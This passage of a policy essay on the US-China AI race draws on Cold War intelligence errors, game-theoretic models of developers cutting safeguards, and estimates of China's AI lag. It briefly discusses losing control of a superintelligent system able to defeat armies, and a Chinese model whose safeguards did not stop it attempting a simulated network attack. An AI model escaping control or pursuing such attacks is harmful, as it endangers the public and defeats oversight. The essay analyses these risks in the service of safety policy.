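During the same period the analysts underestimated Soviet medium bombers, which could reach Europe. They expected the number to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival sees the world as one does. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, so they expected Soviet planners to do the same. But the Soviet Union had American bombers and their bases close to its borders and built its forces accordingly.

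### The missile gap

The mistake about missiles was larger. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. With enough of them, the Soviets might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back.

Until March 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The analysts responded by moving the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecasting a huge force, which Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction".

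The table gives some of their forecasts from 1957 to 1965. The three forecasts from 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and all other figures come from Garthoff. The important number was launchers ready for use, because a stored missile cannot be fired at once.

| Forecast | For | Launchers expected | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
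| Air Force, 1960 | mid-1961 | 200 | 4 |
| CIA, 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 4 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | 4 |
| Air Force, December 1960 | mid-1965 | up to 1,200 | 209 |
| All agencies, 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Air Force, 1964 | mid-1970 | 600–900 | 1,371 |
| All agencies, 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |

The agencies had much the same evidence but interpreted it differently. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, CIA, Army and Navy analysts thought the missile had unsolved engineering problems. The Air Force thought it had no problems and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The Air Force also wanted more missiles and bombers, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in a low estimate of Soviet missiles. Their forecasts were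 the closest to the truth but still more than ten times too high.

In 1961 satellite photographs led American analysts to lower their estimate of the Soviet missile force. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives their September figure as 10 to 25 launchers. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had built only a few of their clumsy first missiles and were waiting for a better model. The Air Force dissented and claimed about 50 launchers. The analysts also noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had contributed to the American mistake by boasting of weapons he did not have.

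Belfield and Ruhl repeat a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles. The declassified September estimate does not contain that figure, which is the number Garthoff gives for the actual force. Even with the new photographs, the analysts could not exclude a force several times larger than the real one. But their short-term forecast was much better than before. They expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number in October 1963 at 105 to 120. The Air Force had expected about 250.

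By then the United States had acted on the earlier figures. Ellsberg says it had about forty ICBMs in 1961, so the missile gap was in its favour. Robert McNamara became secretary of defence that year. According to Weapons and Warfare, he said in 1967 that the government had been unsure of Soviet intentions and had built Minuteman and Polaris missiles to be safe. He did not think the decision unjustified.

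Garthoff counts 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers that the United States added between 1963 and 1967, after its analysts had dropped their claim of a missile gap. The false estimate therefore can't explain all of those weapons. By then, the weapons programmes had contracts, factories and supporters, and some Americans wanted superiority whatever the Soviets did.

The Air Force had also warned in 1960 that the Soviets might use their advantage within two years to force the United States to back down. A crisis came in 1962, when Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness in long-range weapons. American intelligence agencies had unanimously concluded that Khrushchev probably wouldn't send the missiles. They had overestimated Soviet strength, and then underestimated the risk he would take because he lacked that strength.

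### The underestimates of the 1960s and Team B

After the missile gap, American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build, as the last rows of the table show. They assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would do. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted to deter an attack and was building more than 1,000. The Air Force's forecast was also too low, but it was the least wrong. In 1966 the Air Force correctly suggested that the Soviets wanted at least as many missiles as the United States. Anyone who had learned from the missile gap to ignore the Air Force would have missed the more accurate forecast.

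As the Soviet force grew, critics accused the CIA of complacency. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let a group of outside experts known as Team B examine the same secret evidence and write a competing report. They objected that the official analysts treated deterrence as an alternative to preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, when the Soviets might want both. They called this "a grave and dangerous flaw" (reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives*, 2025). The criticism had some basis, since the low forecasts of the 1960s came partly from assuming that the Soviets wanted only deterrence.

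Team B's own forecasts were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile defence that the Soviets never fielded. It denied that economic problems would restrain Soviet military spending, but Soviet leaders had just slowed that spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

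American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and Team B considered this ominous. But if finding such a system would have been alarming, not finding one should have been at least slightly reassuring. Because Team B treated the absence of evidence as another reason for fear, no observation could have lowered its estimate. This is close to the circular argument in Kaufmann's definition.

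Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He was not neutral, having worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, but the Backfire count and the missing missile defence do not depend on his opinion. He thinks the exercise changed the official estimates very little. But its conclusions reached the press and fed fears of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. A large American build-up followed in the 1980s. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses whether Team B contributed to the build-up, which the order of events alone cannot show.

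### The biological weapons that American intelligence missed

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak and said so, but it did not understand the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

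Satellites were less useful for detecting biological weapons than they had been for missiles. An ICBM needs a large launching site, while a plant that grows anthrax for weapons can look from above like one that makes vaccines. The best evidence came from a person who had worked inside.

The Soviets had misjudged the Americans too. They built their programme at least partly because they assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty, but President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 and had its weapons destroyed. Like the United States in 1944, the Soviets were racing a rival that had already stopped. Someone in Moscow who argued for restraint would have been right about the Americans, even though Americans who trusted the Soviets to keep their promise would have been wrong.

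### How often governments race against nobody

In their essay, Belfield and Ruhl describe "mistaken sprints", crash programmes that a country starts because it wrongly believes a rival is ahead or close behind. They argue that in both the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, talented people joined a race that did not exist and brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Einstein later called his letter to Roosevelt the great mistake of his life. Belfield and Ruhl recommend better intelligence about rivals and a calm assessment of it, but accept that some sprints are justified.

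Two examples can show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Belfield and Ruhl chose cases in which the fear turned out to be false. A fair count, which nobody seems to have made, would also include races in which both sides were competing and cases in which a government ignored a real rival, as with the Soviet bomb of 1949. In an online discussion of the same history, Ruhl warned of hindsight bias. He argued that the scientists had to weigh the possible outcomes, including a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons, and that their decision was right given what they knew.

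Their case is stronger for the missile gap than for the German bomb. In 1942 nobody had good evidence about Germany, and waiting for it might have been disastrous. By 1960 the Army, the Navy and the CIA had given reasons to doubt the Air Force, and satellites were about to provide much better evidence. A government that expects to learn the answer within a year can often take reversible steps, such as keeping more bombers in the air, before it commits to a thousand missiles.

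### Whether the comparison with AI holds

People who doubt the AI race often cite the missile gap. He and Heeks's *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews major policy documents and 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", which it traces to an October 2018 *Wired* article. Supporters of the Cold War comparison point to military investment in AI and the ideological conflict between the United States and China. Critics reply that the comparison exaggerates Chinese abilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and could become self-fulfilling.

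Critics who say Americans exaggerate China's AI progress need current evidence, and much of theirs is old. One work in the review noted that the United States had produced 61 notable machine learning models and China 15. Another used company values and patents from around 2020. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released a model in early 2025 that performed about as well as some leading American ones, and Parrack's 2026 estimate puts the American research lead at only a few months. Readers who remember only the missile gap will suspect that Americans overestimate China, and those who remember the Soviet atomic test of 1949 will suspect the opposite, but neither case can be used to determine whether Parrack's estimate is too high or too low.

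The Cold War comparison is more useful for understanding incentives. The Air Force had an interest in making the Soviet threat look large, and AI companies that want government money or weaker rules have an interest in making the Chinese threat look large. He and Heeks cite Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Critics say he warned Washington about China while pursuing investments in the Chinese AI industry, although his warnings could still have been right.

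The feedback that Garthoff described is also a risk in AI competition. The scholar Jinghan Zeng, whom He and Heeks cite, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. According to He and Heeks, this is partly a response to American talk of a race. If so, American officials who quote Chinese speeches as proof of a race may be quoting statements that their own rhetoric helped prompt.

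Khrushchev bluffed about Soviet progress in missiles, and a country could bluff about AI too. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others might then spend heavily to match something that does not exist.

Missiles were easier to count than AI systems are. In 1961 a photograph of a launching site could settle an argument that had lasted four years. Data centres are also visible from above, but a photograph of one does not show what its models can do or whether an army uses them. In this respect AI resembles the Soviet biological weapons programme more than the missile force. But Chinese companies publish some of their best models, so American researchers can test them directly, which nobody in Washington could do with a Soviet ICBM. The unreleased work and the Chinese government's plans for it remain hidden.

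The two rivalries also differ in structure. The Soviet Union and the United States developed their missiles separately, but American and Chinese researchers have worked together, and Chinese companies have relied on American chips. Each country can therefore affect the other's progress in ways that neither superpower could in 1960. He and Heeks add that framing the competition as a contest between two powers leaves out much of the world. In the patent data they cite, companies in the European Union were level with Chinese ones.

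The largest difference between the missile gap and the AI race is that analysts in 1960 knew what an ICBM could do and disagreed about how many the Soviets had. People who now fear that China will reach superintelligence first disagree about what such a system could do, and even perfect knowledge of Chinese laboratories would not settle the question. The German bomb is a closer parallel, because nobody had built an atomic bomb in 1942, and supporters of a new Manhattan Project for AI prefer this comparison. Even then, physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation of the military advantage of being six months ahead in AI.

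## When a rival's progress makes it rational to accept more risk

A government that avoids the mistakes of the Cold War and learns exactly how far its rival has got still has to decide whether the rival's progress justifies taking more risk. Game theorists study such decisions with race models, which reduce a race to a few quantities: how likely each side is to win, how likely each is to cause a disaster, and how much each would mind losing. Nobody can measure these quantities well for AI, but a model lets people check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In these models, a rival's progress justifies only some risky moves.

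### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model that many later researchers have used. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

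For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It would lose to a less capable team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7. The less capable team would then have an even chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, which is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

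Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in races the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

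Enmity and the number of teams both strongly affect the risk. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams and e at 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A higher μ always lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

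More surprisingly, the risk rises as teams learn more about capability. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, there are no disasters if the teams know nobody's capability. If each team knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is 42 per cent. The stronger team then wins, but its lead over the other limits how much safety it can maintain, and that lead may be very small.

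There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, a race in which teams know each other's capabilities can be safer than one in which each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

These results complicate Belfield and Ruhl's advice to gather better intelligence about rivals. In 1960, better intelligence would have calmed the Americans by showing that they were far ahead. But an accurate report that a rival is close behind can make both sides less careful.

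The model simplifies by assuming that every team has the same level of enmity, that each chooses its safety level only once, and that somebody always builds the AI, so the teams cannot agree to stop. An equilibrium only predicts what self-interested teams would do, and does not justify the risk they impose on everyone else.

### When cutting a safeguard pays

A simpler example with invented numbers helps show how large the effects have to be. A developer that keeps a safeguard has a 60 per cent chance of beating its rival and, if it wins, a 5 per cent risk of a disastrous accident. Dropping the safeguard raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent and its accident risk to 15 per cent. If the rival wins, its accident risk is 10 per cent. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and the rival's safe win 1 − e, or v for short.

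- Keeping the safeguard is worth 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90 × v = 0.57 + 0.36v.
- Cutting it is worth 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.90 × v = 0.595 + 0.27v.

Cutting the safeguard is rational only if v is below about 0.28 (e above about 0.72). The developer must think its rival's safe victory would be less than about 28 per cent as good as its own. That might be true if the rival's victory meant permanent subjection to a dictatorship, but not if it meant losing a market to a foreign company.

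If cutting the safeguard raises the chance of winning only to 62 per cent, cutting is worth 0.527 + 0.342v, which is less than the 0.57 + 0.36v from keeping it, whatever the value of v. Even a developer that considers its rival's victory as bad as extinction (e = 1) should therefore keep the safeguard. For cutting to be the better choice, it would have to raise the chance of winning to just over 67 per cent when e is 1, and above 75 per cent when e is 0.5.

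A necessity claim therefore needs both high enmity and a safeguard that greatly affects who wins. Speakers usually spend more time on the enmity. Zuckerberg warned that a month's delay could endanger American leadership, but he did not say how much the delay would raise the chance of losing it. Using the numbers in the example, he would have to show an increase of at least seven percentage points.

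The case for cutting the safeguard is stronger when the rival is careless. If the rival's accident risk is 40 per cent instead of 10, cutting it is worthwhile whenever v is below about 0.42. This gives some support to people who worry that China would build unsafe AI, but cutting the safeguard makes a disaster less likely overall only if the rival's accident risk is above 75 per cent.

With the original numbers, the cut nearly doubles the overall chance of disaster, from 7 per cent to 13.5 per cent. A third country that does not care who wins would bear the extra danger and gain nothing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a similar problem between companies, each of which gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. A risk can therefore serve a company's own interests even when everyone else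 would be right to forbid it.

### How the rival's response changes the answer

Suppose now that the rival can respond by cutting a safeguard too, which would raise its accident risk from 10 to 20 per cent. The developer's chance of winning falls to 50 per cent if only the rival cuts, and returns to 60 per cent if both do. The table shows how much each combination is worth to the developer, for three values of a safe win by the rival.

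| What happens | v = 0.2 | v = 0.35 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their safeguards | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.750 |
| Only the developer cuts | 0.649 | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| Only the rival cuts | 0.555 | 0.615 | 0.675 |
| Both cut | 0.574 | 0.622 | 0.670 |

When v is 0.2, the developer does better by cutting its safeguard, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both cut and both end up worse off than if they had kept their safeguards. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When v is 0.35, the developer wants to keep its safeguard if the rival keeps its own, and to cut it if the rival cuts. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. A false report that the rival has cut its safeguard could alone start a race that neither side wants. When v is 0.5, the developer should keep its safeguard even if the rival has cut its own.

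*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a laboratory race game took their opponent's previous choice into account, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that competition can lead people to take risks they fully understand, although a game cannot reproduce the pressures on a president or a chief executive.

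In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that better safety technology can make things worse through what they call risk compensation. In their model, two states choose whether to deploy a dangerous technology now, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait and learn more. When the most powerful version becomes a little safer, a state that had held back may decide to use it.

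The same thing can happen in the invented example. Suppose v is 0.35 and the rival keeps its safeguard, so the developer keeps its own. Researchers then lower the accident risk of going without the safeguard from 15 to 12 per cent. Cutting the safeguard is now worth about 0.71 instead of 0.69, so the developer cuts it. The overall chance of disaster rises from 7 to 11.4 per cent, even though the technology has become safer.

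This does not make safety research harmful in general. Stafford and colleagues find that past a certain point, every further improvement reduces the total risk, because the states are already using the most powerful version. The states reach that point sooner when enmity is high, but higher enmity itself never reduces the risk in the model.

They also find that the danger can be greatest when the trailing state hates its rival and is still close enough to win by cutting corners. A state that is far behind may give up, and one that has drawn level may be able to compete without being reckless, so the closest race is not always the most dangerous.

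### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Some critics accept that AI could give its owner control of the world and argue that this is a reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as supporters of a race do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that, if so, a race creates three dangers.

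**War.** If China believed that an American system would make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. China would have no such reason if it had not noticed the threat, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide so many data centres, supplies and researchers. China might also hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

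Losing control of an AI system would be most dangerous if the system could defeat every army. Katzke and Futerman add that only a sudden leap in ability could give one state a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. Such a leap would also leave the least time to develop ways to control the system.

Whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies. A project to defend democracy from China might therefore give a few Americans the means to end democracy in the United States.

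Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected the other to race. An agreement would then need enough inspection to reassure both sides, but not perfect inspection, because neither side would gain by cheating on a partner that was keeping its word.

The best reply is that this shows only that two careful states do better than two racing ones, not that one state should be careful while the other races. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports the reply. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, and puts its own survival first, it will build.

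That example leaves out two of the three dangers. If the American project also carried a separate 15 per cent chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer. The example also sets enmity at its maximum. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Someone who agreed with Compton would build only if the threat from China were much larger.

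Whether the race is a trap therefore depends on how large the gains and dangers are. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, compares them in a model where two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. A is the value of finishing first, B is the value of finishing second, and c is a loss that both suffer if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the slower one finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

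Suppose x is 0.3 and finishing first is worth 10 points more than finishing second. Accelerating alone then gains 2 points. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is 3, they can both develop at the normal pace, provided that each trusts the other to do the same. A decisive advantage would raise both the value of finishing first and the cost of losing control, so we can't tell which kind of race it is just by assuming such an advantage. Abraham and colleagues argue that in both cases the countries need ways to verify what the other is doing.

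How much risk is rational also depends on what happens if both sides stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody then builds superintelligence. Since its rival is not about to win, a country deciding whether to break such a pause weighs the value of winning against the danger of its own system. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the country should keep to the pause once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

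That threshold does not depend on how much the country hates its rival. Enmity was decisive in the earlier models because one side always won. Enmity can justify taking risks against a rival that is already racing, but not breaking an agreement that the rival is keeping. One reader of the post objected that the leaders who decide may value winning far more than the public does, for example because they hope superintelligence would let them live much longer.

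Supporters of a race can answer that no such agreement exists and that China will race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible and points out that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to do so. But American restraint will not prevent China from racing if China has already decided to race whatever happens, and no model can establish whether it has.

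### Who would spend a lead on safety

Amodei hopes to escape this dilemma by building a lead and using part of it for safety. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States and China were level, both would have good reason to keep pushing forward. A country can build a lead by speeding up, but that leaves it less time to be careful, which is one reason he favoured export controls.

Race models give this idea some support. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, when everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, halving the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the winner's safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In its "pacing strategy", the leader moves some distance beyond what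 safety research can handle, then pauses until the research or the rival catches up.

But a leader does not always pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. A leader that thinks the danger is small will use its lead to make money or get further ahead.

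In these models, each competitor makes its own decisions. Several companies share the American lead over China, and they also compete with one another. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google could continue. Anthropic would fall behind them, and the United States would have used little of its lead for safety.

Amodei recognised this problem. He told ChinaTalk that a law could bind all the American companies at once, whereas nothing similar could bind China. He also accepted the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down by law, calling it "absolutely correct". In his view, such a law has to wait until the American lead is large enough, so opponents can always reply that it is not large enough yet.

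Gan models the period between AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In his model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three and serves their joint interests, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, so the comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more informative than the percentages.

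On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

### When to spend it

A country that paused too early might have only weak models to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that safety research needs advanced models, both to experiment on and to help with the research. If that is right, six months of safety work on weak models could be worth much less than six months on dangerous ones.

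Pausing too late is also a mistake, because extra safety research can reduce only the danger still to come. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months. In his model, a year of safety research reduces the later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been, so half a year reduces it to about 60 per cent. If the country paused for six months at the start, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to a little under 60, or from 25 per cent to about 16 in his more optimistic case. Amodei's six months would be worth having in either case but would leave most of the risk.

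The best time to pause may also be when pausing is hardest. In Gan's model, progress speeds up so much that a company three months from the end is only about halfway there. A leader with a three-month advantage at the finish would therefore be far ahead of its rival, but waiting three months would let the rival catch up. The people who had promised to be careful later would have to give up their advantage when it was largest.

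They would also need to know how much of it was left. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less able to sustain pacing when they can hide their most advanced models, because a firm can then break away before its rival notices. Information made races more dangerous in the older model because teams there choose their safety level once, and so can use the information only to decide how far to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so openness lets each check that the other has slowed down.

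A rival may speed up when the leader pauses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states and calls one possible result "subversion". The leader fears a catastrophe and expects to win, so it pauses, while the trailing state sees a chance to overtake and races. The leader's pause may still be the right decision, but the world is less safe than the leader's precautions would make it seem, because the trailing state is taking the risks.

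Building the lead can add to this danger. Werner (2024) warns in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that restrictions may lead China to try harder to catch up. In the model by Stafford and his colleagues, a lead is safest when the rival has no real chance of winning. Export controls that anger China but leave it in contention could therefore make it more reckless.

A government that intends to use its lead to improve safety could commit to doing so in advance. For example, Congress could require every American developer to stop for six months of testing once its AI could do most AI research without human help, unless an independent body found that China was less than a year behind. The law would specify what evidence the body needed to cancel the pause. Companies would still have a reason to exaggerate China's progress as the pause approached, so the body would need to examine the evidence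 itself.

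## How close China is and what it is trying to build

Published estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI range from about two months to about ten. Most compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries.

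### How researchers measure the gap

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the closed models. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. Kimi scored 337, and Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first scored at least as high. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

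This method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The lead that Amodei wants to use for safety is the time China still needs to reach the current American level. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368, and nobody knows when a Chinese model will match it. If a chip shortage slowed Chinese companies, the lead would be longer than 93 days. Companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

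The US government estimates a larger gap. In April 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) used a method based on item response theory, which was developed for analysing exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as questions, and uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each model's capability and each task's difficulty. A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance the further its capability exceeds that difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

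DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On one university's maths competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A company can choose which results to publish, and its models' training data may include questions from public tests. CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were further behind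 on private tests (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months).

CAISI is not neutral, since its job is to help secure American leadership in AI and Trump's AI Action Plan ordered it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But it would have had reason to report a small gap if it wanted to frighten Congress, or a large one if it wanted to advertise American products. The separate analysis of private tests reached a similar figure, which makes CAISI's estimate more credible.

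Skill at cyberattacks matters more to an army than skill at competition maths. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber skills compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two slightly older Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

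The table also includes two broader estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists measurements on Epoch's general capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models' overall scores, average since January | 4 months |
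| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |

These figures cover different skills and models, so averaging them would not give the true gap. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over time. But none of these estimates puts China ahead or years behind.

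A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders, so this does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-guarded company, though it might well succeed against a small, poorly protected one.

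### Why the gap in chips is so much larger

The two countries are much further apart in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. China also makes few advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the two countries, cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, but that Chinese AI companies lack the revenue and capital to keep up.

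Chinese models can be only a few months behind American ones even though China has far fewer chips, because no country uses all its chips to train a single model. Suppose the United States has seven times as many chips as China, and the leading American company trains its best model on 3 per cent of the American chips. A Chinese company could match that with 21 per cent of China's chips, though this would leave fewer for everything else.

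A follower also needs less computing power than the leader did. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every six months, a company that reaches that ability six months later needs half as much. It can reduce this further through distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

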